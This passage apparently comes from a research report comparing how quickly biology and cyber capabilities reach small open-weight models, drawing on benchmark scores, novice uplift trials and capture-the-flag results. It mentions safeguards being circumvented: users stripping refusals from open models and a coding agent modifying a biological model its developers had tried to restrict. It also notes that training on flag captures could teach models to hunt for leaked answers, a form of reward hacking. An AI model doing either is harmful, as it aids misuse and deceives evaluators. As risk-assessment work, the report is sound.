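Methods such as debugging a program or solving an equation depend less on model size. The same method comes up in many worked examples, and each one reinforces it, whereas every fact needs examples of its own. That makes methods easier to pass on by distillation. For its V4 models, DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding. A single student model then generated its own attempts at problems, and the training software adjusted it, word by word, towards what the relevant specialist would have written. According to DeepSeek, as summarised in *Do LLMs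 Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026), V4-Flash can approach V4-Pro's reasoning when given more time to think, but it stays behind on some tasks that need a lot of knowledge. One example is the 24-point gap on SimpleQA Verified, which DeepSeek attributes to the difference in parameter count.

### Can a small model look things up instead?

A model that can search the web or a folder of documents does not need to memorise as much. Seven hundred gigabytes of text fits on an ordinary hard drive, which is far cheaper than the same amount of graphics memory. *RPDR* (2026), a paper on answering obscure questions, reports that models tend to confuse rare facts with more popular ones, and its method gives the model relevant documents to read instead. This objection is largely right for facts that someone has written down and the user knows to ask about. In the security exercise described earlier,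 a small model with a library of reports did slightly better than Kimi K3 on the research step.

Searching well takes skill, though. *AgentFloor* (2026) tested how reliably open-weight models use tools such as search. Models with only 3 or 4 billion parameters were reliable when a task needed one tool. When a task needed two tools in sequence, none of the models tested clearly reached 80% reliability, although one with 2 billion parameters reached 70%. This weakness may be temporary, because DeepSeek-V4 treats deciding whether to search, writing the query and judging how authoritative the sources need to be as separate tasks, and a small model could learn all three procedures from a larger one.

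Finding the right information is harder when the user overlooks a clue and the model doesn't ask about it. A beginner whose cell culture has died can search for possible causes, but an expert might see a slight cloudiness in the dish and know what to search for. A model that has learned from many accounts of failed cultures can ask whether the dish looks cloudy, while a model without that background depends on the beginner to mention it.

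Sources also disagree. Benjamin and Lawrence found that Li's answer key gave Keokradong as the highest peak in Bangladesh, while newer surveys favour Saka Haphong. A search can turn up both names, and the model then has to work out that one source is out of date. Two laboratory protocols can both be current and still conflict, because they suit different equipment or strains. Background knowledge seems to help even when the right document is available. NanoKnow found that when models were given text containing the answer, accuracy still tended to be higher for answers that had appeared more often in training.

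The text a model reads also takes up memory on the graphics card, and two or three scientific papers can easily use as much as a long answer from a reasoning model. Newer designs, including DeepSeek-V4's, compress this stored data, so the problem is shrinking.

Tacit knowledge is the hardest kind to replace with a search tool, because nobody has written it down. o3's success at troubleshooting virology protocols suggests that large models have learned some of it anyway. They may combine hints from thousands of papers and forum posts, none of which would answer the question by itself. If so, a small model with a good search tool should come close to a large one on questions with written answers, but fall further behind on troubleshooting.

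## Biology and virology test scores by model size

If small models mainly lack rare facts, they should do nearly as well as large ones on textbook biology and much worse on the practical details of laboratory work. Two tests come close to measuring these abilities separately. One covers recall of facts relevant to biological weapons, and the other covers troubleshooting failed virology experiments.

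### Recall

WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, has 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions. Academics and technical consultants wrote them as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and removed the most sensitive material before releasing the test.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives scores for 18 models tested by July 2025. All 18 beat the expert baseline of 60.5%. The smallest, Qwen 2.5 7B from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 73.5%.

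The effect of size is clearest within a model family, because its models share most of their training methods and data. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 71.6% with 8 billion parameters, 83.2% with 70 billion and 85.1% with 405 billion, so most of the gain came by 70 billion. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 also gained little from 32 billion parameters (80.7%) to 72 billion (81.3%).

Guessing makes the scores look closer together than the models' knowledge really is. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest at random, then:

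score = k + (1 − k) / 4

By this formula, Qwen 2.5 7B answered roughly 65% of the questions without guessing. OpenAI's o4-mini, which had the top score of 87.7%, answered roughly 84% without guessing. Correcting for guessing therefore widens the gap between them from 14 points to 19.

Beating the expert baseline is limited evidence of expert-level ability. The baseline comes from two people, who had up to a week and could not look anything up. Choosing the right answer from four is also easier than producing it, and developers may have trained their models on the questions, which are public.

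The test also can't measure a lag of a few months, because frontier scores have almost stopped rising. Llama 3.1 405B, which was about level with the best closed model when Meta released it in July 2024, scored 85.1%. Nine months later, o4-mini scored 2.6 points more, a gain of about 0.3 points a month. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives a margin of error of about two points for scores in this range, and an error that large would change the estimated lag by about seven months.

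### Practical troubleshooting

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is much harder. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety published it in April 2025. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories, and many include images. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), 57 virologists helped develop the test, and many questions came from problems in their own experiments. They tried to write questions that a web search would not easily answer, so the VCT is a better test of tacit knowledge than WMDP-Bio.

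Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect ones. A random guess would be right one time in 16 on a question with four statements, and about one time in a thousand on a question with ten. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%.

In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biology filter turned off. The model scored 52.0%, the highest score SecureBio had measured, and did better than every expert who had taken the test.

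SecureBio released a second version in July 2026 with 279 questions, of which 172 need images and 107 are text only. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models on the text-only questions, including the company's own model, Beam. Experts averaged 21.1% on these questions, and the best open model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%.

### The scores side by side

The table below lists models by size, with closed-weight models last. The last column gives the version of the VCT, because scores on different versions are not directly comparable. "Not found" means that we found no score, though someone may have run the test.

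| Model | Released | Total parameters | Recall (WMDP-Bio) | Troubleshooting (VCT) | VCT questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Sept 2024 | 7 billion | 73.5% | not found | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 8 billion | 71.6% | not found | |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 8 billion | 78.6% | not found | |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | March 2025 | 24 billion | 79.4% | not found | |
| QwQ-32B | March 2025 | 32 billion | 82.2% | not found | |
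| Qwen 3 32B | April 2025 | 32 billion | 83.4% | not found | |
| Code World Model | Sept 2025 | 32 billion | 78.1% | 23.8% | Text only, 2025 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 117 billion | 86.3% | 40.7% | Text only, 2025 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 400 billion | 86.4% | 27.3% | Text only, 2025 |
| Qwen3-Coder | July 2025 | 480 billion | 83.2% | 25.7% | Text only, 2025 |
| Beam | Nov 2026 | 501 billion | not found | 52% | Text only, 2026 |
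| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 685 billion | 86.3% | not found | |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | not found | 52% | Text only, 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | not found | 50.5% | Text only, 2026 |
| GPT-4o (Nov 2024 version) | Nov 2024 | undisclosed | 85.5% | not found | |
| o3 | April 2025 | undisclosed | not found | 43.8% | All, 2025 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | undisclosed | 87.7% | not found | |
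| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | undisclosed | not found | 52.0% | All, 2025 |

Meta tested the four models from Code World Model to Qwen3-Coder on both tests. Reflection AI supplied the 2026 text-only scores, and Shanghai AI Lab supplied the remaining recall scores.

Code World Model (CWM), which Meta built for programming, is the only small model in the table with both scores. VCT scores are missing for the other six, for gpt-oss-20b, and for newer small models such as Qwen 3.5 9B and Qwen 3.5 35B. Both Qwen models date from early 2026 and appear in *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical reasoning. The evidence on small models' troubleshooting ability therefore comes from one coding model released more than a year ago.

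Among the models Meta tested, recall scores tracked model size more closely than troubleshooting scores did. Llama 4 Maverick has more than 12 times as many parameters as CWM and scored eight points higher on WMDP-Bio, which tests recall. On the VCT, which tests troubleshooting, it scored only 3.5 points higher, well within the margins of error of six to eight points. Qwen3-Coder, which is larger than Maverick, scored two points higher than CWM on the VCT. The much smaller gpt-oss-120b scored at least 13 points higher there than either Maverick or Qwen3-Coder.

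The largest models did not score highest on the VCT, as they should have if storing facts were the main obstacle to troubleshooting. Something else must have limited most open models in 2025.

### How long the lags are

Qwen 3 32B is the best match for recall in small models. It scored 83.4% in April 2025. Llama 3.1 405B, which was level with the frontier in July 2024, had already scored higher that month, so the lag was at least nine months. It could be longer, because the comparison includes no frontier models from before July 2024. However, frontier scores rose slowly, which makes any estimate of the lag from this test unreliable.

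CWM's troubleshooting score of 23.8% is close to the expert average. AI Frontiers reports that GPT-4o did better than 53% of the experts on questions in their own fields, so it also roughly matched a typical expert. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and updated it that November. CWM was released in September 2025, which is a lag of 16 months from the first version or 10 months from the update. The comparison is rough because GPT-4o's ranking includes questions with images and CWM's score does not.

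CWM's lag of 10 to 16 months on the VCT is longer than the six to twelve months that Epoch AI found for small models in general. But Epoch AI's figure is for the best small model on each test, and CWM is unlikely to be the best at biology, since Qwen 3 32B beat it by five points on recall. One small model, gpt-oss-20b, was 8 to 15 months behind on general tests, which is about the same as CWM's lag. CWM's score therefore does not show that virology ability reaches small models more slowly than other abilities do.

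Larger open-weight models were closer to the frontier. In August 2025, gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7% on the text-only questions, about the level o3 had reached on the full test four months earlier. The lag was about eight months if o1, released in December 2024, would also have scored that high on the text-only questions.

The 2026 scores can't extend this comparison. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 came out in the same month and both scored 52%, but only GPT-5.5 had to answer questions with images. If those are harder for models, GPT-5.5 would score higher on text questions alone, and DeepSeek V4 Pro would be behind.

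Three other SecureBio tests avoid this problem because they contain no images. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory work. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical work with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider most open to misuse. World-Class Biology requires written answers that draw on knowledge only a few specialists have.

| Test | Expert reference | CWM | gpt-oss-120b | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.5 |
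|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% | 32.7% | 47.4% | 59.3% | 56.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | 31.2% | 48.1% | 60% | 64.7% |
| World-Class Biology | 14% | not found | not found | 47.9% | 53.2% |

On routine molecular biology, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released three months earlier. Until then, GPT-5.5 had the highest score among the models SecureBio had tested that answered more than half the questions, so open-weight models lagged by less than three months on this test.

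The lag was longer on rare knowledge, at least seven months. GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, refused about 16% of the World-Class Biology questions and scored 63.2% on the rest. Counting the refusals as wrong lowers its score to about 53%, which is still above Kimi K3's. Reflection AI and SecureBio graded the written answers separately, which could explain some of the difference in scores, but probably not all of it.

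GPT-5.5 scored higher on the pathogen test than Kimi K3 did three months later, so the lag was at least three months. SecureBio updated the test in between, so the two models may not have answered identical questions.

The lag is short on routine biology and longer on rare knowledge, which fits the part of the hypothesis about obscure facts. Kimi K3 can store far more than a small model, so if it is seven months behind on rare knowledge, small models are probably further behind. The published scores don't show by how much.

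### What differs besides size

#### Refusals

Refusals lower scores on these tests too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on the pathogen test, and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. Reflection AI counts a refusal as a wrong answer on the VCT and on the molecular biology and pathogen tests. On World-Class Biology, it also reports scores that exclude refusals, and excluding them raises Beam's score from 37.9% to 39.8%.

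Leaving out refused questions can instead make a model's score too high, because the remaining questions may be easier. Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the molecular biology questions but did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, so treating its partial score as a full one would increase Kimi K3's estimated lag from under three months to more than a year.

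Refusals do less to prevent misuse of open models, because users can often remove them. A score that counts refusals as errors can therefore underestimate what a determined user could learn from an open model.

#### Training data

CWM and Qwen3-Coder are coding models, so their developers had little reason to train them on virology. That might explain why both scored close to the expert average on the VCT despite a 15-fold difference in size. A general model as small as CWM might do better, as Qwen 3 32B did on recall.

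gpt-oss-120b had the highest VCT score of the four models Meta tested, despite OpenAI's filter on dangerous biology. The filter may have had little effect on the score, because SecureBio left openly hazardous material out of the test.

#### Reasoning effort

Many recent models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Shanghai AI Lab tested several models with and without this step on WMDP-Bio and ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about correcting faulty laboratory protocols.

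| Model | Recall, without reasoning | Recall, with reasoning | ProtocolQA, without reasoning | ProtocolQA, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 77.0% | 78.6% | 29.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 82.9% | 83.4% | 46.3% | 63.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.3% | 87.1% | 63.0% | 73.2% |

Reasoning barely changed recall, as in Li's tests of factual knowledge, but on ProtocolQA it added 23 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 17 points for the 32-billion-parameter one. Model size had no clear effect. Llama 3.1, which doesn't reason at length, scored 46.3% with 8 billion parameters and 45.4% with 405 billion.

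Part of troubleshooting is therefore following a procedure, such as checking each step against what should have happened. This may help explain the VCT scores too, since Meta ran gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning setting, while Maverick and Qwen3-Coder do not reason at length. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because CWM also reasons before answering and scored no higher than Maverick and Qwen3-Coder.

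#### Scoring rules

The VCT's all-or-nothing scoring makes differences between models look larger. Suppose a question has six statements and a model's errors on them are independent. A model that judges each statement correctly 80% of the time gets the whole question right 26% of the time (0.8 to the sixth power). With 90% accuracy on each statement, it gets the whole question right 53% of the time, so a ten-point improvement per statement about doubles its score.

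Meta's own test of laboratory knowledge, the BioKnowledge Proxy, includes questions with one correct answer and questions with several. On the single-answer questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 76.5% and CWM scored 69.5%, a gap of 7 points. On the multiple-answer questions, they scored 42.2% and 28.7%, a gap of 13.5 points.

The large gap in points on the VCT is therefore weak evidence that small models are further behind in virology than in textbook biology. A lag measured in months is less affected because it depends on which model scored higher, not by how much.

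Small samples are another problem. The 2026 version of the VCT has 107 text-only questions, so each one is worth almost a full point. Beam scored 1.5 points higher than Kimi K3, which has more than five times as many parameters, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

### What has reached small models

Small models already have broad textbook knowledge of biology. A 7-billion-parameter model scored higher than the experts on WMDP-Bio in 2024, and 32-billion-parameter models came within about five points of the best score in 2025.

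Small open models can also find many faults in written protocols on multiple-choice questions. Qwen 3 32B with reasoning scored 63.0% on ProtocolQA, the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning, which was released two months earlier. Human experts scored 79.0%. CWM, which runs on one graphics card, matched the expert reference scores on the VCT and on the molecular biology and pathogen tests, so a model of that size can answer practical questions about as well as a typical specialist.

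Small models did much worse when they had to find mistakes without a list of options. In BioLP-Bench, a model must identify the mistake in a laboratory protocol that would ruin the experiment. In Shanghai AI Lab's tests, the best small model, QwQ-32B, scored 21.6%, compared with 38.4% for human experts and 45.1% for o4-mini. But DeepSeek-R1, about 21 times the size of QwQ-32B, scored only 20.9%. As on the VCT, the main gap in 2025 was between a few closed models and almost every open one, whatever its size.

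These scores also depend on the grader, because another AI model marks the answers. AI Frontiers gives o4-mini's BioLP-Bench score as 34%, which is 11 points below Shanghai AI Lab's figure and below the experts' score. The gap between o4-mini and QwQ-32B is probably too large for a change of grader to erase, but the claim that o4-mini beats human experts is much less certain.

Meta also tested how much a search tool helps. It gave models questions that each depended on a particular scientific paper, first without help and then with a tool that searched a collection containing all the relevant papers. Scores rose sharply, and with the tool, CWM did about as well as Qwen3-Coder, which is 15 times larger. A real user would have a harder time, because nobody would have gathered the right papers in advance.

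Large open-weight models now match or exceed the VCT score that o3 reached in April 2025, at least on text-only questions, but it is unclear whether small models do. If Epoch AI's general lag of six to twelve months applied to virology, the best small model should have reached o3's level by about April 2026. Running the VCT on a recent small model such as Qwen3.8-27B, with the same settings SecureBio uses for every model on its dashboard, would test this prediction. A score near 44% would mean that practical virology knowledge spreads about as fast as other abilities, while a score still near CWM's 24% would be strong evidence that it spreads more slowly.

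## Whether higher biology scores mean more practical help

A lag in biology scores matters only if a higher-scoring model helps people more. The best evidence comes from trials that directly measure how much models help people. Two large trials that appeared in February 2026 tested novices with models from around mid-2025, but one found little benefit and the other found a large one.

### In the laboratory

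For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the methods they would need. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They were given five tasks that together represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with harmless substitutes for anything dangerous. They were told the goal of each task but had to work out the methods and materials themselves.

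The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. In the AI group 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing human cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% to 62.5%) and significant (p = 0.025), although the researchers did not correct for testing several outcomes. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner.

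Hong and colleagues then split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the group without AI on 21 of them. They also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They decided on the pooled analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

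The low completion rates are the trial's biggest weakness. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. With the rates they got, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The finding of "no significant difference" therefore doesn't mean that the models were useless, though it does make a very large benefit unlikely.

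Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, those using AI came to find it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

### At a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult problems from eight benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English and film, answered the written questions, with AI on some and without it on others. The other 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, did the long technical tasks, usually one each, either with AI or without it. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes to 13 hours.

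Access to AI raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a little more than a threefold increase. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts averaged 22.2%. On the test of practical work with human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, while experts averaged 31.0%. The comparison favors the novices because they had up to 90 minutes per question, while experts had 15 to 30.

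Models often did better alone than novices did with AI help. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, and many novices seem to have rejected or misunderstood correct advice.

AI made no significant difference on one long virology task, where novices scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without it. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so a model had less to find. This fits the earlier point that a good library can replace some of a model's stored knowledge.

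About 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. So for this kind of question in 2025, an open-weight model's lack of developer-run filters would have made little practical difference.

### Why both results can be right

Participants in both studies could use nearly the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain the larger benefit at the computer.

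Chance probably can't explain all of it either. If accuracy starts at 5%, the interval Zhang and colleagues report works out to a 2.4- to 5.3-fold improvement. The interval for a typical laboratory task, 0.74 to 2.62, barely overlaps that range. The comparison is rough, because a high starting rate leaves less room to improve. More than half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, so even perfect advice could not have doubled the success rate on that task.

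A more likely explanation is that the two studies measured different kinds of work. A novice can complete a written test by copying the model's answers, but in a laboratory they still have to carry out the advice and notice when something looks wrong. A model can help them spot problems only if they describe or photograph what is happening, and 40% of the AI group in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image.

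The internet was also a better alternative to AI models in the laboratory than on the VCT. VCT questions are deliberately hard to answer with a web search, so people who have only the internet score poorly. Videos of common laboratory techniques are easy to find.

Neither study shows what happens with more experienced users. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the benefit in cell culture, but nearly all of their participants had very little experience.

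### Open and small models in the trials

The laboratory trial used only closed-weight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their misuse classifiers switched off. It added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 once they came out. The main models in the computer study were also closed-weight.

Reflection AI ran a much smaller trial with two open-weight models, its own Beam and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Twenty people without science backgrounds, ten using each model, had five hours to write a laboratory plan involving a dangerous virus. Nobody did any laboratory work. An expert scored the plans and gave zero to nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total.

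| Trial | Novices | Type of work | Comparison group | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Laboratory tasks | Internet only | Closed |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Questions and programming | Internet only | Mainly closed |
| Reflection AI | 20 | Written plan | None without AI | Open, 501 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters |

Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion because it had no comparison group without AI. It was also too small to give a precise estimate, since one high score among ten people is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. Beam's lower scores may reflect refusals rather than less knowledge. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%.

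There seems to be no published trial of a small model, so any estimate of how much one would help has to be indirect.

The 2025 trials are a reasonable guide for large open-weight models. Anyone with suitable hardware could download gpt-oss-120b, which was about as good as o3 at virology questions, six months before the laboratory trial's results appeared in February 2026.

VCT scores allow a crude estimate of how much a small model would help novices. Novices with AI scored 27.7%, about 63% of the 43.8% that o3 scores alone. Code World Model, the 32-billion-parameter coding model, scored 23.8% on the text-only questions. If novices using it also got 63% of its score, they would reach about 15%, roughly three times what novices managed with the internet. This is only a guess, because the questions were not identical and participants could use several models. But it suggests that a small model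 can be more than a year behind the frontier and still help novices much more than a web search does, which lag figures don't show.

### Biology done through software

Some biological work is done entirely on a computer, such as designing DNA sequences, analysing data or writing instructions for a laboratory robot. A coding agent, meaning a model that writes code, runs it and corrects its own mistakes, can do much of this itself. The user doesn't have to understand each step, which removes one of the problems novices had in the laboratory.

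*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three tasks of this kind. All eight beat the median human expert on every task they did not refuse. The table gives the average over the three tasks for four of the models. It leaves out the other four because they refused all or nearly all attempts at one of the tasks.

| | Weights | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Closed | 91% |
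| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 | Open | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | 62% |
| Human experts | | 25% |

The two open-weight models, both from early 2026, scored about the same as Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. That is consistent with a lag of less than a year, though the scores are imprecise because they come from ten attempts per task. Both open models scored far below the best closed model.

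Open models have improved since. In November 2026, Reflection AI tested 13 open models on one of the three tasks, and 11 solved every case in at least one of three attempts.

The experts' low average makes the models look further ahead than they are. Liu and colleagues asked the experts to write code for jobs they would normally do with dedicated design software, and some of the experts' mistakes were programming errors. The tasks also suit coding agents unusually well, because most can be completed just by writing code. Models did worst on the task with no published method.

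Even so, the results matter for the lag. Novices in the computer study gained most on one of these tasks, averaging 16.7% without AI and 77.8% with it. Both groups scored zero on another of the three. Liu and colleagues also replaced some of the hands-on skill with software by having o4-mini write the instructions for a laboratory robot to carry out a routine, harmless procedure. A human passed error messages back to the model until the code ran, and the procedure then worked in all three experiments.

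*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, an analysis by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a similar shift. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Anthropic's agent Claude Code to modify an open biological AI model in a way its developers had tried to prevent. It took one weekend and about $760. An expert had earlier needed several weeks for similar work, but without some training code that other researchers later published. According to the analysis, this particular result adds little risk, because better public models already exist, and the improvement on unfamiliar data was not statistically significant.

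Small models probably catch up sooner on biological tasks that are mostly programming than on those that rely on biology knowledge, because programming depends more on procedures than on stored facts. They are still less reliable when a job needs several tools in sequence, so they may take longer to manage a whole biological project than any one part of it.

Better programming won't help where the obstacle is a lack of data. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, cost about $1 million in 2021. The experimental data it relied on had cost about $12 billion to collect. They think a lack of data may also strongly limit harmful uses, but they are unsure, and the effect probably varies by problem.

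### Whether hands-on skill is the bottleneck

The laboratory trial may mean that lack of knowledge was never the main obstacle. If novices fail because of poor technique or an untrained eye, a model with more virology knowledge won't help much. The lag between frontier and open models would then hardly matter, since neither could get most novices through the work.

Evidence from working scientists gives this reading some support. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory. Current models also have trouble with practical judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five frontier agents the records from 20 real points at which a laboratory had to choose its next experiment. The best two met about 41% of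 the criteria, which came from what the laboratory had decided. This may understate the agents' judgement, because a different choice is not always wrong. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed but had failed to apply it.

The other reading is that the models gave participants bad advice, and that newer models would give better advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) is a reanalysis of the participants' conversations with the models by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. It found that the models had often been wrong and that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. If this reading is right, a trial of 2025 models understates what a novice could do now.

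The details of the original trial favour this second reading, at least in part. Growing cells depends heavily on touch and sight, yet more than half of the novices managed it without AI, which surprised the researchers. Novices did much worse at DNA assembly, which depends more on choosing the right materials, and the models often recommended the wrong ones. AI users first requested materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to request the right ones. Recommending the wrong materials is a failure of knowledge and reasoning, which better models can fix.

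Open-weight models may no longer share this failure. Kimi K3 scored 59.3% on the test of routine molecular biology, ten points more than the models in the computer study scored alone. If novices needed better advice, large open-weight models may already supply some of it, though small models probably supply less.

Only new trials can settle how much each obstacle matters. Reflection AI has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, but a convincing trial would have to be large. If 6.6% of people succeed with the internet alone, a trial needs about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Comparing the internet, a small model and a frontier model would take about 750 people, nearly five times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. Scoring people on how many steps they complete would reduce the number needed, and would also show whether they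 got stuck on the advice or on the hands-on work.

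## Finding and exploiting single software flaws

A computer can often check within seconds whether a hacking attempt has worked, whereas Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks of laboratory sessions to see whether novices could grow cells and assemble DNA with a model's help. This faster feedback is the main reason to expect small models to catch up sooner on narrow cyber tasks, which each test a single skill, than on laboratory biology.

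### Why quick checks help

Many narrow tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program or website to retrieve a hidden string of text, called the flag. Cybench, for example, takes about 40 exercises from four professional competitions. According to *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), software compares each answer with the real flag, and a model gets up to three submissions per exercise.

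Quick checks help a model decide when to stop and when to try something else. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) describes such a set-up for small models that run on a user's own computer. A model that submits a wrong flag can change its approach and submit another. A model that solves an exercise on one attempt in ten has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model may repeat the same mistake, but a wrong flag delays the work by a few minutes, whereas a dead cell culture can delay a biology experiment by days.

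Quick checks also make it easier to collect good training data. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) describes how researchers had two large open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3-0324, attempt a collection of exercises. The models solved 274 of them. The researchers kept 486 successful attempts, with at most two per exercise from each round of sampling, and fine-tuned smaller models on them. This is distillation with an automatic filter, so nobody had to read the attempts to choose which ones to train on.

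Z.ai, a Chinese company, used a more elaborate version to train its model GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, AI agents built practice environments, and other agents graded the model's work. Z.ai trusted a grader only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one.

A captured flag doesn't prove that the model found the intended flaw, though. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that developers can train on successful attempts without examining how the model succeeded. A model that found a leaked answer would get the same credit as one that exploited the flaw, and training could then teach it to look for leaks.

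### Scores of models under 40 billion parameters

CTF-Dojo tested Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba released in April 2025, before and after this training. The table adds two older results for OpenAI's GPT-4, one from *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* and one from *CyberEvolver* (2026).

| Exercises | Level | GPT-4 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | High school | 40% | 65.9% | 83.5% |
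| NYU CTF Bench | University | 5.0% | 4.7% | 10.4% |
| Cybench | Professional | not found | 5.0% | 17.5% |

Training on 486 examples raised the number of exercises solved across the three sets from about 71 to about 103 out of 323. That is a large gain for so few examples, but the trained model still failed more than four out of five professional exercises.

On the university exercises, Qwen3-32B roughly matched GPT-4, which OpenAI first released in March 2023. That suggests a lag of about two years, much longer than the six to twelve months Epoch AI found for small models on general tests. But the estimate is based on nine or ten solved exercises per model, and the two models used different agent software. The lag was shorter on the easier school exercises, where Qwen3-32B did much better than GPT-4.

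Frontier models were much further ahead by then. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the best models in AISI's tests solved nearly all medium-to-hard exercises. Those exercises were not the ones in the table, so we can't use them to calculate a lag in months, but Qwen3-32B was clearly far below that level.

Small models improved a lot over the following year. Li, W and colleagues (2026) report in *Feyospace-v1* that a specialised security model scored 63.24% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws in real software, and ranked tenth on the test's public leaderboard on September 1, 2026. This appears to be the model they built on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-27B.

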